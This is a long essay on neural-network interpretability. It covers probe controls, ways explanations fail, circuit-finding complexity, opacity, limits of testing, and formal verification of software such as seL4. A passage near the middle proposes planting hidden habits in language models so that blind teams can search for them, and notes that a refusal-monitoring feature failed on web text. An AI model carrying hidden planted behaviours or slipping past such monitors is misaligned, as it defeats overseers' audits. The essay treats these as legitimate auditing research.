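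The researchers tried this on three uses of probes, each time with 100 random networks. In the trained BERT, probes for telling positive reviews from negative ones did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer. Their better-than-chance accuracy was therefore no evidence that BERT represents a reviewer's opinion. BERT may still do so in some way, since its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers.

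Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better than the control only in BERT's middle layers. A probe can identify parts of speech with little information from the network, because many words nearly always belong to the same one.

The third test used probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. The probe scored about 0.45 on the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. In this test the researchers kept those numbers as trained and randomised only the layers, and the score fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did somewhat better than the randomised ones, and clearly better towards the end. Pythia had therefore learned some geography, but much of it was already in the numbers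 for each token. Comparing the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with all of it.

The choice of control determines what the comparison can show. Randomising all the weights shows whether training contributed anything, and randomising only the layers shows what the trained layers add to the token table. Neither control requires training a new model, so the computation involved is a poor reason to omit them.

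### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Researchers often call all such problems fragility. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four:

- Estimation error: the result depends on which examples the researchers happened to use, on random choices in the method, or on tests they failed to correct for.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when researchers look for one neuron per concept in a network that spreads concepts over many neurons.
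- Mismatch between measurement and claim: the researchers measure one thing and claim another. A successful probe shows that the internal values contain some information, which is no proof that the network uses it.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

More data can reduce estimation error, and statisticians can calculate by how much. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for methods that label neurons in image models. Such a method compares a neuron's activity on a set of test images with a list of concepts, and picks the concept that matches best. If the method measures a match by accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with m concepts, n randomly chosen images and a permitted risk of δ, every measured accuracy will be within

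√( ln(2m/δ) ÷ 2n )

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a risk of 5%, that comes to 2.3 percentage points. Yan and colleagues also propose drawing new samples from the test images many times, labelling the neuron again each time, and reporting a set of possible labels instead of a single one.

A measurement can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. In one simulation, a neuron is active on 5% of images, and a rare concept appears in one image in 1,000. The neuron and the concept agree on 95% of the images, because usually the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. But when the neuron is active, the concept is present only 1.8% of the time. Labelling the neuron with this concept because of the 95% accuracy would therefore be badly wrong about what the neuron does.

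The calculation also assumes that later images resemble the test images. Yan and colleagues imagine a model for chest X-rays with a neuron labelled "lung opacity" that in fact responds to hospital-specific markings. If the markings and the opacity always appear together in the test images, adding more images from the same hospital will make researchers surer of the label without making it more likely to be right.

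### Several explanations that fit

An explanation is identifiable if the evidence singles it out from all its rivals. To make this exact, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler model that answers questions about the network. Researchers have to state which questions they care about, which explanations they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

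L(e) = the average, over all the questions, of the distance between the network's answer and e's answer.

The task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore.

A tiny network shows how this can fail. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a network that is responsible for a given task. To find the circuit here, a researcher keeps some units, sets the others to 0, and checks whether the output stays the same. The table gives the outputs, with two interventions in the last columns. If a circuit that leaves out a unit is correct, changing that unit should have no effect.

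| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B, and rules out the only circuit that also predicts the interventions. From the first two columns, one could report only that either unit is enough and that the test can't show which one the network relies on.

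Removing units one at a time can mislead researchers. If units A and B back each other up, the output stays the same when either is removed alone, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Large networks have such backups too. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described how other parts of a language model can compensate when one is disabled, which they named the hydra effect.

In this example, setting A or B to 1 settles the question, and an explanation that fails one test stays ruled out however many tests are added. But someone has to think of the right intervention. This was easy with two units, but in a large network a backup may operate only for certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose it.

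Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks to see how often rival explanations arise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, including in random networks. Many circuits remained even when they required a circuit to reproduce the behaviour and be as small as possible. Exhaustive search is practical only for tiny networks, so these results don't show how many rivals a typical explanation of a large model has. But they do mean that finding one circuit that works is weak evidence that no other would.

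Some researchers believe that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. The argument about identifiability doesn't refute them, but they still need evidence that distinguishes the right algorithm from its rivals before they can claim to have found it. The uncertainty is about the short description that people want to use in place of a network's parameters. The long dispute over whether small networks add numbers by the clock or the pizza method was about such descriptions. The networks themselves are not ambiguous, since nobody doubts what A and B do in the example, and the parameters of a large open model are equally public.

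The paper's remedy is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers should say which questions their explanation is meant to answer, how large its remaining error is, how much it changes with the data and settings, and how it compares with a random control. If several explanations hold up, they should report all of them. As the paper acknowledges, this won't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour a theory they prefer, but readers will be able to see the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce ideas rather than test them.

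### Tests that an explanation could fail

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask for similar discipline from researchers who want to use explanations to judge and repair models. They want explanations to be falsifiable (some result could prove them wrong), reproducible and predictive. None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards, but the ratings are rough, and five of the twelve are "maybe".

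Their example of a success is a concept bottleneck model, which is trained to recognise concepts chosen by experts and to base its answer on them. In one study of knee X-rays, the model's performance improved significantly when experts corrected the concepts it had identified. If a concept did not matter to the answers, correcting it would not improve them, so a failure would be visible. The drawback is that experts must define the concepts for each new task. A second success is Sieve, a project on models that write code. Its developers adjusted features related to regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and this improved the model's results on examples involving regular expressions.

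Adjusting features often works less well. Lee and colleagues cite research in which the same adjustment had the intended effect on some inputs but failed or did harm on others. If a feature stood for one concept, its effects should be more consistent.

Researchers should also compare an intervention with a control, a random change of the same size, because a large enough change to almost anything inside a network will alter its output. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison when they also swapped what lay outside the J-space. Even a good result against a control is not conclusive, because an intervention can produce the expected output by activating a pathway that the network was not using before, as Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023. The best interventions are ones where rival explanations predict different outputs, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0.

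Reproducibility is weaker evidence that an explanation is right than it seems. Lee and colleagues may well be right that probes are reproducible, but a probe can succeed just as reproducibly on a network that has learned nothing.

New inputs can help to decide between explanations that fit all the old ones. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and has a neuron that makes it choose masculine forms. Suppose all the doctors in the examples so far were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron could stand for "doctor", in which case the model guesses people's gender from their job, or it could stand for "male". A sentence about a male nurse would help here, because the neuron should be active if it stands for "male" and inactive if it stands for "doctor".

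Explanations have failed on new inputs in practice. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues studied a feature, identified from chats, that was connected with refusing requests. It did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model. Developers who relied on it to monitor refusals might have missed this if they tested only on chats.

The remaining test is to try a method on a system whose workings are already known. Researchers can build a network by hand to follow a chosen algorithm, or train one to have a particular hidden behavior, and then see whether the method finds what they put there. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on processors, since there is little reason to trust a method on a brain if it can't find the adder in a 6502. The objection to their comparison also applies here. A mechanism that someone designed may be tidier than one that emerged in training, so a method could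 find either one and miss the other.

A habit that researchers train into an ordinary language model, like the hidden biases in Anthropic's model, is probably closer to the habits models learn without anyone planting them. In a harder test than Anthropic's, one team would plant the habit and another would search for it without being told what it is. The first team should also hand over some models with no planted habit, to see whether the second team reports finding one anyway.

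## Which limits on comprehension would remain with better tools?

A team that found every habit planted in a test model would still not understand the whole model. Some people say this is nothing new, because nobody understands all of the Linux kernel or a modern processor either. Others reply that engineers can understand a kernel or a processor piece by piece, but that nobody can do this with a neural network.

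### Understanding by pieces

Different people know a laptop's wireless chip, operating system and browser, and their descriptions together explain how it loads a web page. No single person needs to know all the parts, and nobody follows the process down to individual logic gates.

This only works if each part has a description much shorter than its inner workings, and behaves as described wherever other parts use it. Together, the descriptions must also be enough to predict what the whole system does. A processor's adder, for example, returns the sum of two numbers whichever program is running, so someone who knows this can ignore its transistors.

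Processors and kernels don't meet these conditions perfectly. Someone who had understood each part of a processor only through its specification would have missed the Spectre attacks.

Each neuron in a neural network does only a little arithmetic, which is easy to describe. But the arithmetic doesn't explain what the neuron contributes to recognising a face, so researchers look for larger parts with stable roles. They have found some, such as the feature that Claude uses both in sums and in journal citations. Others, such as the refusal feature identified in chats, did not carry over to new kinds of text. Nobody has shown that parts with stable roles explain most of what a large model does.

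These parts may also not match any human concept. Robin Hill, a computer science lecturer who writes for Communications of the ACM, asks why anyone would expect a network that recognises dogs to have a node for "wet nose". She points out that people may not know which features they use to recognise a dog. If she is right, researchers may have to learn new concepts before they can describe a network's parts.

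*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* compares neural networks with Deep Blue, IBM's chess program. Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in the program meant, and predict with some confidence how changing one would affect its play. The article estimates that interpretability has achieved less than a thousandth of this understanding, and notes that the figure was not calculated. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a book that warns against advanced AI.

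The website also praises a demonstration by the research lab Transluce. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, had given 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates and Bible verses, for which 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed this activity, the model gave the correct answer. The website notes that such a fault would have been trivial to find in a five-line program.

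People can know what every part of a program means and still be unable to predict what the whole program will do. Deep Blue's engineers knew much more about their program than engineers know about a learned model, because they designed it. But they could not foresee its moves without running it. If they could have, they could have played chess as well as it did.

### Too many states to check

A program with 300 independent on-off settings has 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90. A machine checking a billion billion states per second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10^35 of them by now, so faster computers will not make it possible to check them all.

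People can often understand such a program without checking every state. If each setting controls only its own lamp, 600 tests are enough, one for each setting in each position. If settings can also affect each other in pairs, there are 44,850 pairs with four combinations each, so 179,400 tests are enough. Someone has to check every state only if any combination of settings might have its own effect.

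The tests cannot show that larger groups of settings don't interact. Somebody has to establish that from the code, which is one reason to look inside a program. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that mathematicians face even more cases when they make a claim about all whole numbers. They can't try every number, so they use methods such as induction, which prove the claim for all of them at once.

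### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some questions about programs have no general solution, however fast the computer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester would be wrong about that program.

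Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to nearly all questions about what programs compute. Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program returns twice its input for every whole number. To find out whether some program P stops when given the input w, one could write a new program, Q:

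```
Q(n):
    run P on w
    return 2 * n
```

If P stops on w, Q continues to its second line and doubles every number. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything. The checker's answer about Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on w, without anyone running Q. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every P and w, so the checker cannot exist.

The same argument works for other properties if the second line runs some program that has the property. If a program that never returns anything also has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property instead.

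Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program. People can still understand particular programs, and anyone can see that one consisting only of `return 2 * n` doubles its input. Checkers such as Stack can also be useful even though they sometimes miss things or give no answer.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) applies Rice's theorem to neuroscience. It defines what it would mean to reverse engineer a neural circuit and shows that, under certain assumptions, no general procedure can do it. It also describes some standard computational systems that can be reverse engineered.

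A finite network can be too large to check completely, even when a complete check is possible in principle. Suppose a network labels pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white. It stops after a fixed number of calculations, so running it on every possible picture would answer any question about which pictures get which labels. But there are 2^784 possible pictures, or about 10^236, so nobody could ever finish. Strictly, Rice's theorem applies only to programs with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but real computers have so many possible states that this exception rarely helps in practice.

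### The cost of finding circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of plain layers of neurons. Transformers also contain such layers.

In one version of the problem, the researcher has a network, a single input and a maximum circuit size. They must find a circuit within that size that gives the same output as the whole network for that input when the other neurons are removed. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but a network of 300 neurons has 2^300 possible sets of neurons, or about 2 × 10^90.

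Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time, though nobody has proved it. The problem is probably harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit then means considering all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on test data but fail elsewhere.

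Some hard problems become manageable if one particular quantity is small. For example, if a method takes 2^k × n steps for a network with n neurons and k layers, a network with a million neurons and 20 layers needs about 10^12 steps, which a computer can do. A method that takes n^k steps would need 10^120. Adolfi and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that neither a shallow network nor a small circuit makes the first kind of method possible for this search.

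They also found no way around this difficulty by using fast methods that guarantee a nearly smallest circuit, or several kinds of method that are only probably right. They got similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes an answer, and neurons that every sufficient circuit must include. Adolfi and van Rooij had already found this kind of hardness in abstract models of biological networks, in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023). It remained even if the researcher had a complete map of the network and could observe and change everything in it, so better instruments alone would not remove it.

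A computer can do other searches quickly. It can find neurons that are strongly active for every picture in one set and for none in another, which is how one might look for a "dog neuron". For a single input, it can also find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron the circuit needs, though the rest may be superfluous.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a small example to show how much such guarantees can differ. Two inputs, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1. Six parts compute the following values:

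- A computes x2.
- B and C each compute x1.
- D and E each compute 1 if x1 and x2 differ, and 0 otherwise.
- F always computes 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts give 1, and 0 otherwise. B and C cancel out, and so do D and E, so the output always equals x2.

| Guarantee | Example of a circuit |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of the parts breaks it | A, B, C, D, E |
| Removing any single part breaks it | A, B, C |
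| Removing any group of parts breaks it | B, D |
| No working circuit has fewer parts | A |

Removing any one part from the circuit A, B, C breaks it, but removing B and C together does not. The circuit B, D has no unnecessary parts, yet it computes x2 less directly than A does. A researcher who found it might describe the network as comparing the inputs, which it does not need to do.

Stronger guarantees take longer to obtain. In a network with 1,000 parts, the weakest guarantee needs roughly ten checks, while confirming that every part is necessary can take up to about a million. Hadad and colleagues used tools for proving facts about networks to make each check cover a continuous range of inputs. They worked with image models that are standard in research on such tools and far smaller than current language models. Their circuits remained faithful throughout the chosen range, whereas tiny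 changes to the inputs could break circuits found by testing samples.

Adolfi's results are about the worst case. Probably no fast method works on every network, but the networks that developers train could be easier. Programs regularly solve large cases of other NP-complete problems, including satisfiability, which asks whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of conditions. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a circuit for a single input can be translated into satisfiability.

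Some researchers doubt that trained networks are generally easy to analyze, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or inconsistent with one another. But poor methods could also produce such circuits in networks that are easy to analyze. Researchers also may not need the smallest circuit, since a larger one made of familiar parts can be easier to understand.

### What a human mind can follow

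A correct explanation doesn't help people who can't follow it. Julian Newman rejects Humphreys' view that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. According to Durán and Formanek, he blames opacity on poor software engineering and holds that "well architected software is not epistemically opaque", because its modules make errors easier to find and correct.

Durán and Formanek distinguish two ways of not knowing the steps of a computation. A person may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them too quickly, or may have access but be unable to check every one. A tool that records every step solves only the first problem. If a program runs a billion steps in one second, a person who checked one step per second without a break would need almost 32 years to check them all.

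What counts as a step depends on what the person already knows. In one of their examples, somebody who understands a processor's circuits writes a machine-code program that prints a short greeting. They can treat an addition as a single step, without working through its gates each time, and still justify everything the program does. Good modules make the same possible for larger programs, which supports Newman's view.

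Durán and Formanek argue that good engineering also creates opacity, because modules hide details, as Parnas intended them to. A programmer may understand a program's structure perfectly and still be unable to say what the machine physically does when the program runs.

Newman and Humphreys partly answer different questions. Newman is right that modules help people find and correct errors, and this often matters more than knowing every step. Humphreys is also right that no one can survey every step of a large simulation, but whether this makes the simulation opaque depends on which steps are relevant. Someone who relies on a sorting module's output doesn't need to follow each comparison if a mathematician has proved that the module always sorts correctly. The comparisons do become relevant if the module leaks a secret through its timing.

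Better tools can therefore move this limit by replacing many steps with one well-supported statement, but the limit remains because people still have to understand the statement and judge its support. Durán and Formanek conclude that results can deserve trust without anyone surveying the steps, if the process that produced them is reliable.

### Are learned models opaque in a new way?

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of black-box AI. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. A partner at the firm made the same claim to the US Senate and later admitted that it was not true.

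Researchers thus agree that the problem is unsolved but disagree about whether it is new. Søgaard (2024) argues in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that nothing about the opacity of neural networks is unique to them. He distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A model is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why it produces its outputs, and training-opaque when they cannot say how its parameters came from the training data. Both kinds concern what Creel calls the algorithm.

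Søgaard asks which of five common properties of networks is enough to cause each kind of opacity. He starts with a small model that people understand, such as a short list of if-then rules, then adds one property and asks whether the model becomes opaque.

| Property | What happens in a small model | Opacity it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Large size | There are too many parts to keep in mind | Inference-opacity |
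| Continuous values | A rule like "older than 15" remains clear | Neither |
| Nonlinearity | The model may work like a tax that starts above a certain income, which people understand | Neither |
| Hidden variables without a given meaning | They may combine inputs, much as mass combines volume and density | Neither |
| Training on small batches in a certain order | A different order may give different parameters | Training-opacity |

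If Søgaard is right, developers would have to describe a large network with far fewer parts to make it transparent. Replacing its continuous values with discrete ones would not be enough. Developers can remove 19 of every 20 parameters from some networks with little loss of performance, but a network that had a million would still have 50,000. A shorter description also tends to be less accurate.

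Size alone probably doesn't explain inference-opacity, though. A balanced set of if-then rules can sort inputs into a million groups by asking only 20 yes-or-no questions about each input. Anyone could follow the 20 questions that led to a particular answer, even without being able to memorise all the rules. A large model is much harder to understand if thousands of parts contribute to every answer and their roles depend on one another. Søgaard considers such interactions and replies that he knows of no small model that is inference-opaque. But specialists apparently misdescribed how a small network does modular addition. Søgaard could still say that even this network was too large to take in.

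Søgaard also considers networks less opaque than people. A doctor might diagnose sleep apnoea partly because her earlier patients with that condition happened to have bushy eyebrows, and perhaps nobody, including her, could tell. With a network, researchers can print out every calculation, and can record the training if they plan ahead. The comparison is fair when a network replaces a doctor's judgement, but a network that replaces an ordinary program should be compared with code, whose author could often have explained why each rule was there.

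Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that recording a network's training would not be enough to understand it. They define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how a network's parameters change during training and why training behaves as it does. They attribute it to three features that networks share with complex natural systems.

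Training is sensitive to how it starts. Stein and Raidl illustrate this kind of sensitivity with a formula from population biology that replaces each value x with 4x(1 − x). A starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530 after ten steps, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. In neural networks, the range from which developers draw the initial parameters can determine whether training works.

Training also involves feedback. Each step changes every parameter by an amount that can depend on all the others, and these changes affect the next step. Finally, training is sensitive to the data and their order. In one experiment, altering a single training image too slightly for people to see changed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

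Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because removing these features would change how networks learn. But sensitivity is less of an obstacle with networks than in weather forecasting, because researchers know a network's initial parameters exactly and can rerun its training under controlled conditions, while meteorologists cannot measure the atmosphere exactly. Stein and Raidl are mainly concerned with a different difficulty, which is that researchers still find it hard to predict the result of a new setting without trying it. Some of this opacity has already proved reducible, since research on initial parameters has given developers rules that work well.

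### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, although they describe training in much the same way. They argue that nothing about it is hidden, since researchers know the equations and can measure every parameter. In their view, the main obstacle is complexity, which physicists have often overcome by describing large systems with a few overall quantities. For example, physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

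They see the beginnings of such a theory, which they call learning mechanics, in five lines of research. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, and can learn about real ones by studying what happens as width or depth approaches infinity. Simple laws relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. Researchers increasingly understand the effects of settings such as the learning rate, and can sometimes choose them on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Different networks also often behave in similar ways.

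Simon and colleagues admit that understanding is still primitive and that developers find most training methods by trial and error. Their evidence gives reason to expect a theory that predicts averages, such as how much a larger model will improve, but that theory might not explain why a particular model rejected a particular loan application. They leave much of that detail to mechanistic interpretability, and they compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

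In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, Dean Ball doubts that anyone will ever fully explain neural networks. He calls them emergent orders, which, like market economies, arise from human action but not from human design. He also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. The only way to find out what an irreducible system will do is to run every step. Wolfram suspects that machine learning succeeds partly because it can use such processes, and that requiring networks to be understandable would make them less capable.

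Ball also cites Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who has suggested that most of a network's features may be too rare for researchers to detect. Olah compares these features to dark matter.

Something can be emergent and still be explained. Ball counts crystals as an emergent order, and physicists can explain how they form. Some trained networks also have a short description. Those that learned modular addition use circles that a few formulas describe fairly well. Nobody knows how much of a large language model has a similarly short description. If Olah is right about rare features, researchers could understand most of what a model usually does and still be surprised by it in unusual situations.

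Ball expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, and denies only that they can make them perfectly predictable. People can also know important things about a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. In the population formula, a tiny error in the starting value soon makes a forecast useless. But if x is between 0 and 1, so is 4x(1 − x), which proves that values that start in that range never leave it.

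## What do tests and proofs establish about a system nobody fully understands?

One line of algebra proves that 4x(1 − x) stays between 0 and 1 for every starting value in that range, whereas a test covers only the values somebody tried. Developers still rely mostly on tests, because testing a program doesn't require understanding how it works inside, and a short calculation shows how much evidence a perfect test record provides.

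### Three divided by n

Suppose that a program fails on any given input with the same unknown probability p, whatever happened on earlier inputs. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes, so one can ask which p would make it only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

After n randomly chosen tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on fewer than about 3 in n inputs. If it failed more often than that, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of finding a failure. The bound comes from setting (1 − p)^n, the chance that a program with failure rate p passes all n tests, equal to 0.05. Because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the solution is p ≈ 3/n.

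After 1,000 tests the bound is 0.3%, which is good enough for many purposes. But the long carries that made the small addition network fail occur in only about one random sum in 22,000. A tester would need about 66,000 sums without a failure to rule out a fault that rare.

Life-critical systems such as aircraft controls have much stricter targets. If a system may fail once in 10^9 hours and each hour counts as one trial, the tester needs 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

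In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a different calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated the average wait for the first failure during testing. The wait is more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

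They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to measure how quickly a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In one experiment, a program at first failed on 98% of inputs, and after six stages of repair it failed on less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the remaining bugs would by then cause failures so rarely that finding the one to fix in the last repair would alone take hundreds of thousands of years.

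The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that at least two versions agree on, so that the system fails only if two of them fail together. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of the same program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing can't establish independence at the level required. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a tester who runs them for a century still has about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure.

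Butler and Finelli wrote that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system. That limit is out of date, at least for software that can run in a simulator. A million copies would get through 3 billion hours in 3,000 hours, about four months. The difficulty is then whether the assumptions behind the formula hold.

The formula requires independent trials, so a million copies that all fly through the same simulated storm count as only one. It also requires inputs drawn from the conditions of use, but the people who build a simulator can include only conditions they have thought of. An attacker deliberately looks for the one input in a trillion that makes a program fail, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs gives little protection.

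Somebody must also recognise each failure, which is easy when a program crashes but harder when it returns a plausible wrong number. The bound also applies only to the program that was tested. A developer who changes it must start counting again, or argue that the change couldn't have mattered. Anthropic's seemingly routine traffic change shows how such an argument can fail.

### What seL4's developers proved, and what they assumed

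A proof covers all inputs at once, so they don't have to be tested one by one. In formal verification, the specification states precisely what a system should do, and the model describes mathematically the program and the machine that runs it. The proof shows that the model meets the specification. Anything assumed without proof is part of the trusted base.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel: an operating-system kernel cut down to the few functions that need full control of the machine. *seL4*, an article by its developers, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. In 2009 the developers completed a proof that the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes. Later proofs cover security properties, including that one application can't change another's data without permission.

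These proofs rule out whole classes of error. For example, they imply that the verified code never reads through a null pointer and has no undefined behaviour, so it can't lose a safety check the way the Linux kernel did. On some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled instructions do what the C code means, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

The developers list what remains in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main assumptions are:

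- The remaining assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- The hardware works as specified, and the kernel manages its caches correctly.
- About 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
- No device that can write to memory by itself, without going through the processor, overwrites the kernel.
- For the proof that secrets stay secret, the model includes every channel through which information can flow.

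The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. A Spectre attack on an seL4 machine would therefore not contradict the proof. A wrong calculation by one of Google's mercurial cores would not contradict it either, because the proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

One part of the proof also depends on human judgement. The kernel uses virtual memory, which can affect how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved a list of conditions that should keep this harmless, but the proof-checking software can't verify that the list is complete. The developers write that readers "have to trust us" on this.

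Because of the proof, someone judging seL4 can start with this short list of assumptions, whereas someone judging an unverified kernel has to worry about thousands of lines of code. seL4's website reports that in more than 15 years nobody found a defect of functional correctness in the verified code, about 10,000 lines. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code.

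This is the project's own account, but outside researchers found something similar in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They used about six years of processor time to test it with randomly generated programs. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested that they could not find compiling a program incorrectly.

### Bugs around the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems whose proofs should have ruled bugs out. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data. Such systems are hard to get right because servers crash and networks lose, delay and repeat messages.

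They searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. By contrast, they found many protocol bugs even in mature systems without proofs.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 | A server applied a repeated message twice and overwrote newer data |
| Specification | 2 | A check tested a condition that was always true |
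| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tools could accept an incorrect program |

The connecting code was typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny part of a trusted base that also includes the operating system. Its bugs came from assumptions much like those ordinary programmers make. Verdi's developers assumed that a server would receive a whole request in one read, but the operating system can deliver it in pieces, and when it did, the server crashed.

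One crash happened in code generated from the verified part itself. If a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the ones it had missed ran out of memory. The function was mathematically correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues found a subtler problem in IronFleet. When a reply is lost, the client resends its request, and the server should not carry it out twice. IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the property they claimed did not include this guarantee. Both sides may be right about the terminology, but a programmer who relied on the proof could still have had a server that charged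 a customer twice.

Three research prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to say how often such problems occur elsewhere. The researchers also concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other parts of the trusted base. But the study suggests testing verified systems at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, since the researchers' tools that target this boundary could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

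A proof or specification of the design alone protects a program less than a proof of its code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports violations of the main safety property of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, in programs that had been through code review and years of use. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in such findings. Still, Raft has a formal specification and a detailed guide for implementers, and neither ensures that a particular program follows the protocol.

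### Contracts for what a processor may leak

When an assumption fails, researchers can sometimes replace it with something they can state and check. After Spectre, *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed contracts that specify, instruction by instruction, which information a processor may leak through timing and caches.

A contract assigns each run of a program a list of observations, such as the memory addresses it used. A processor satisfies the contract if, whenever two runs of the same program have the same observations, an attacker who watches the hardware can't tell the runs apart, whatever their starting states.

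Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, illustrates this with an imaginary processor that takes 32 clock cycles to divide, but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1. One contract allows each division to reveal its divisor. The processor satisfies this contract because only the divisor affects the timing. Another contract allows a division to reveal only the number being divided. The processor violates this one because dividing 0 by 0 takes one cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32, while the contract requires both to take the same time, since the number being divided is the same.

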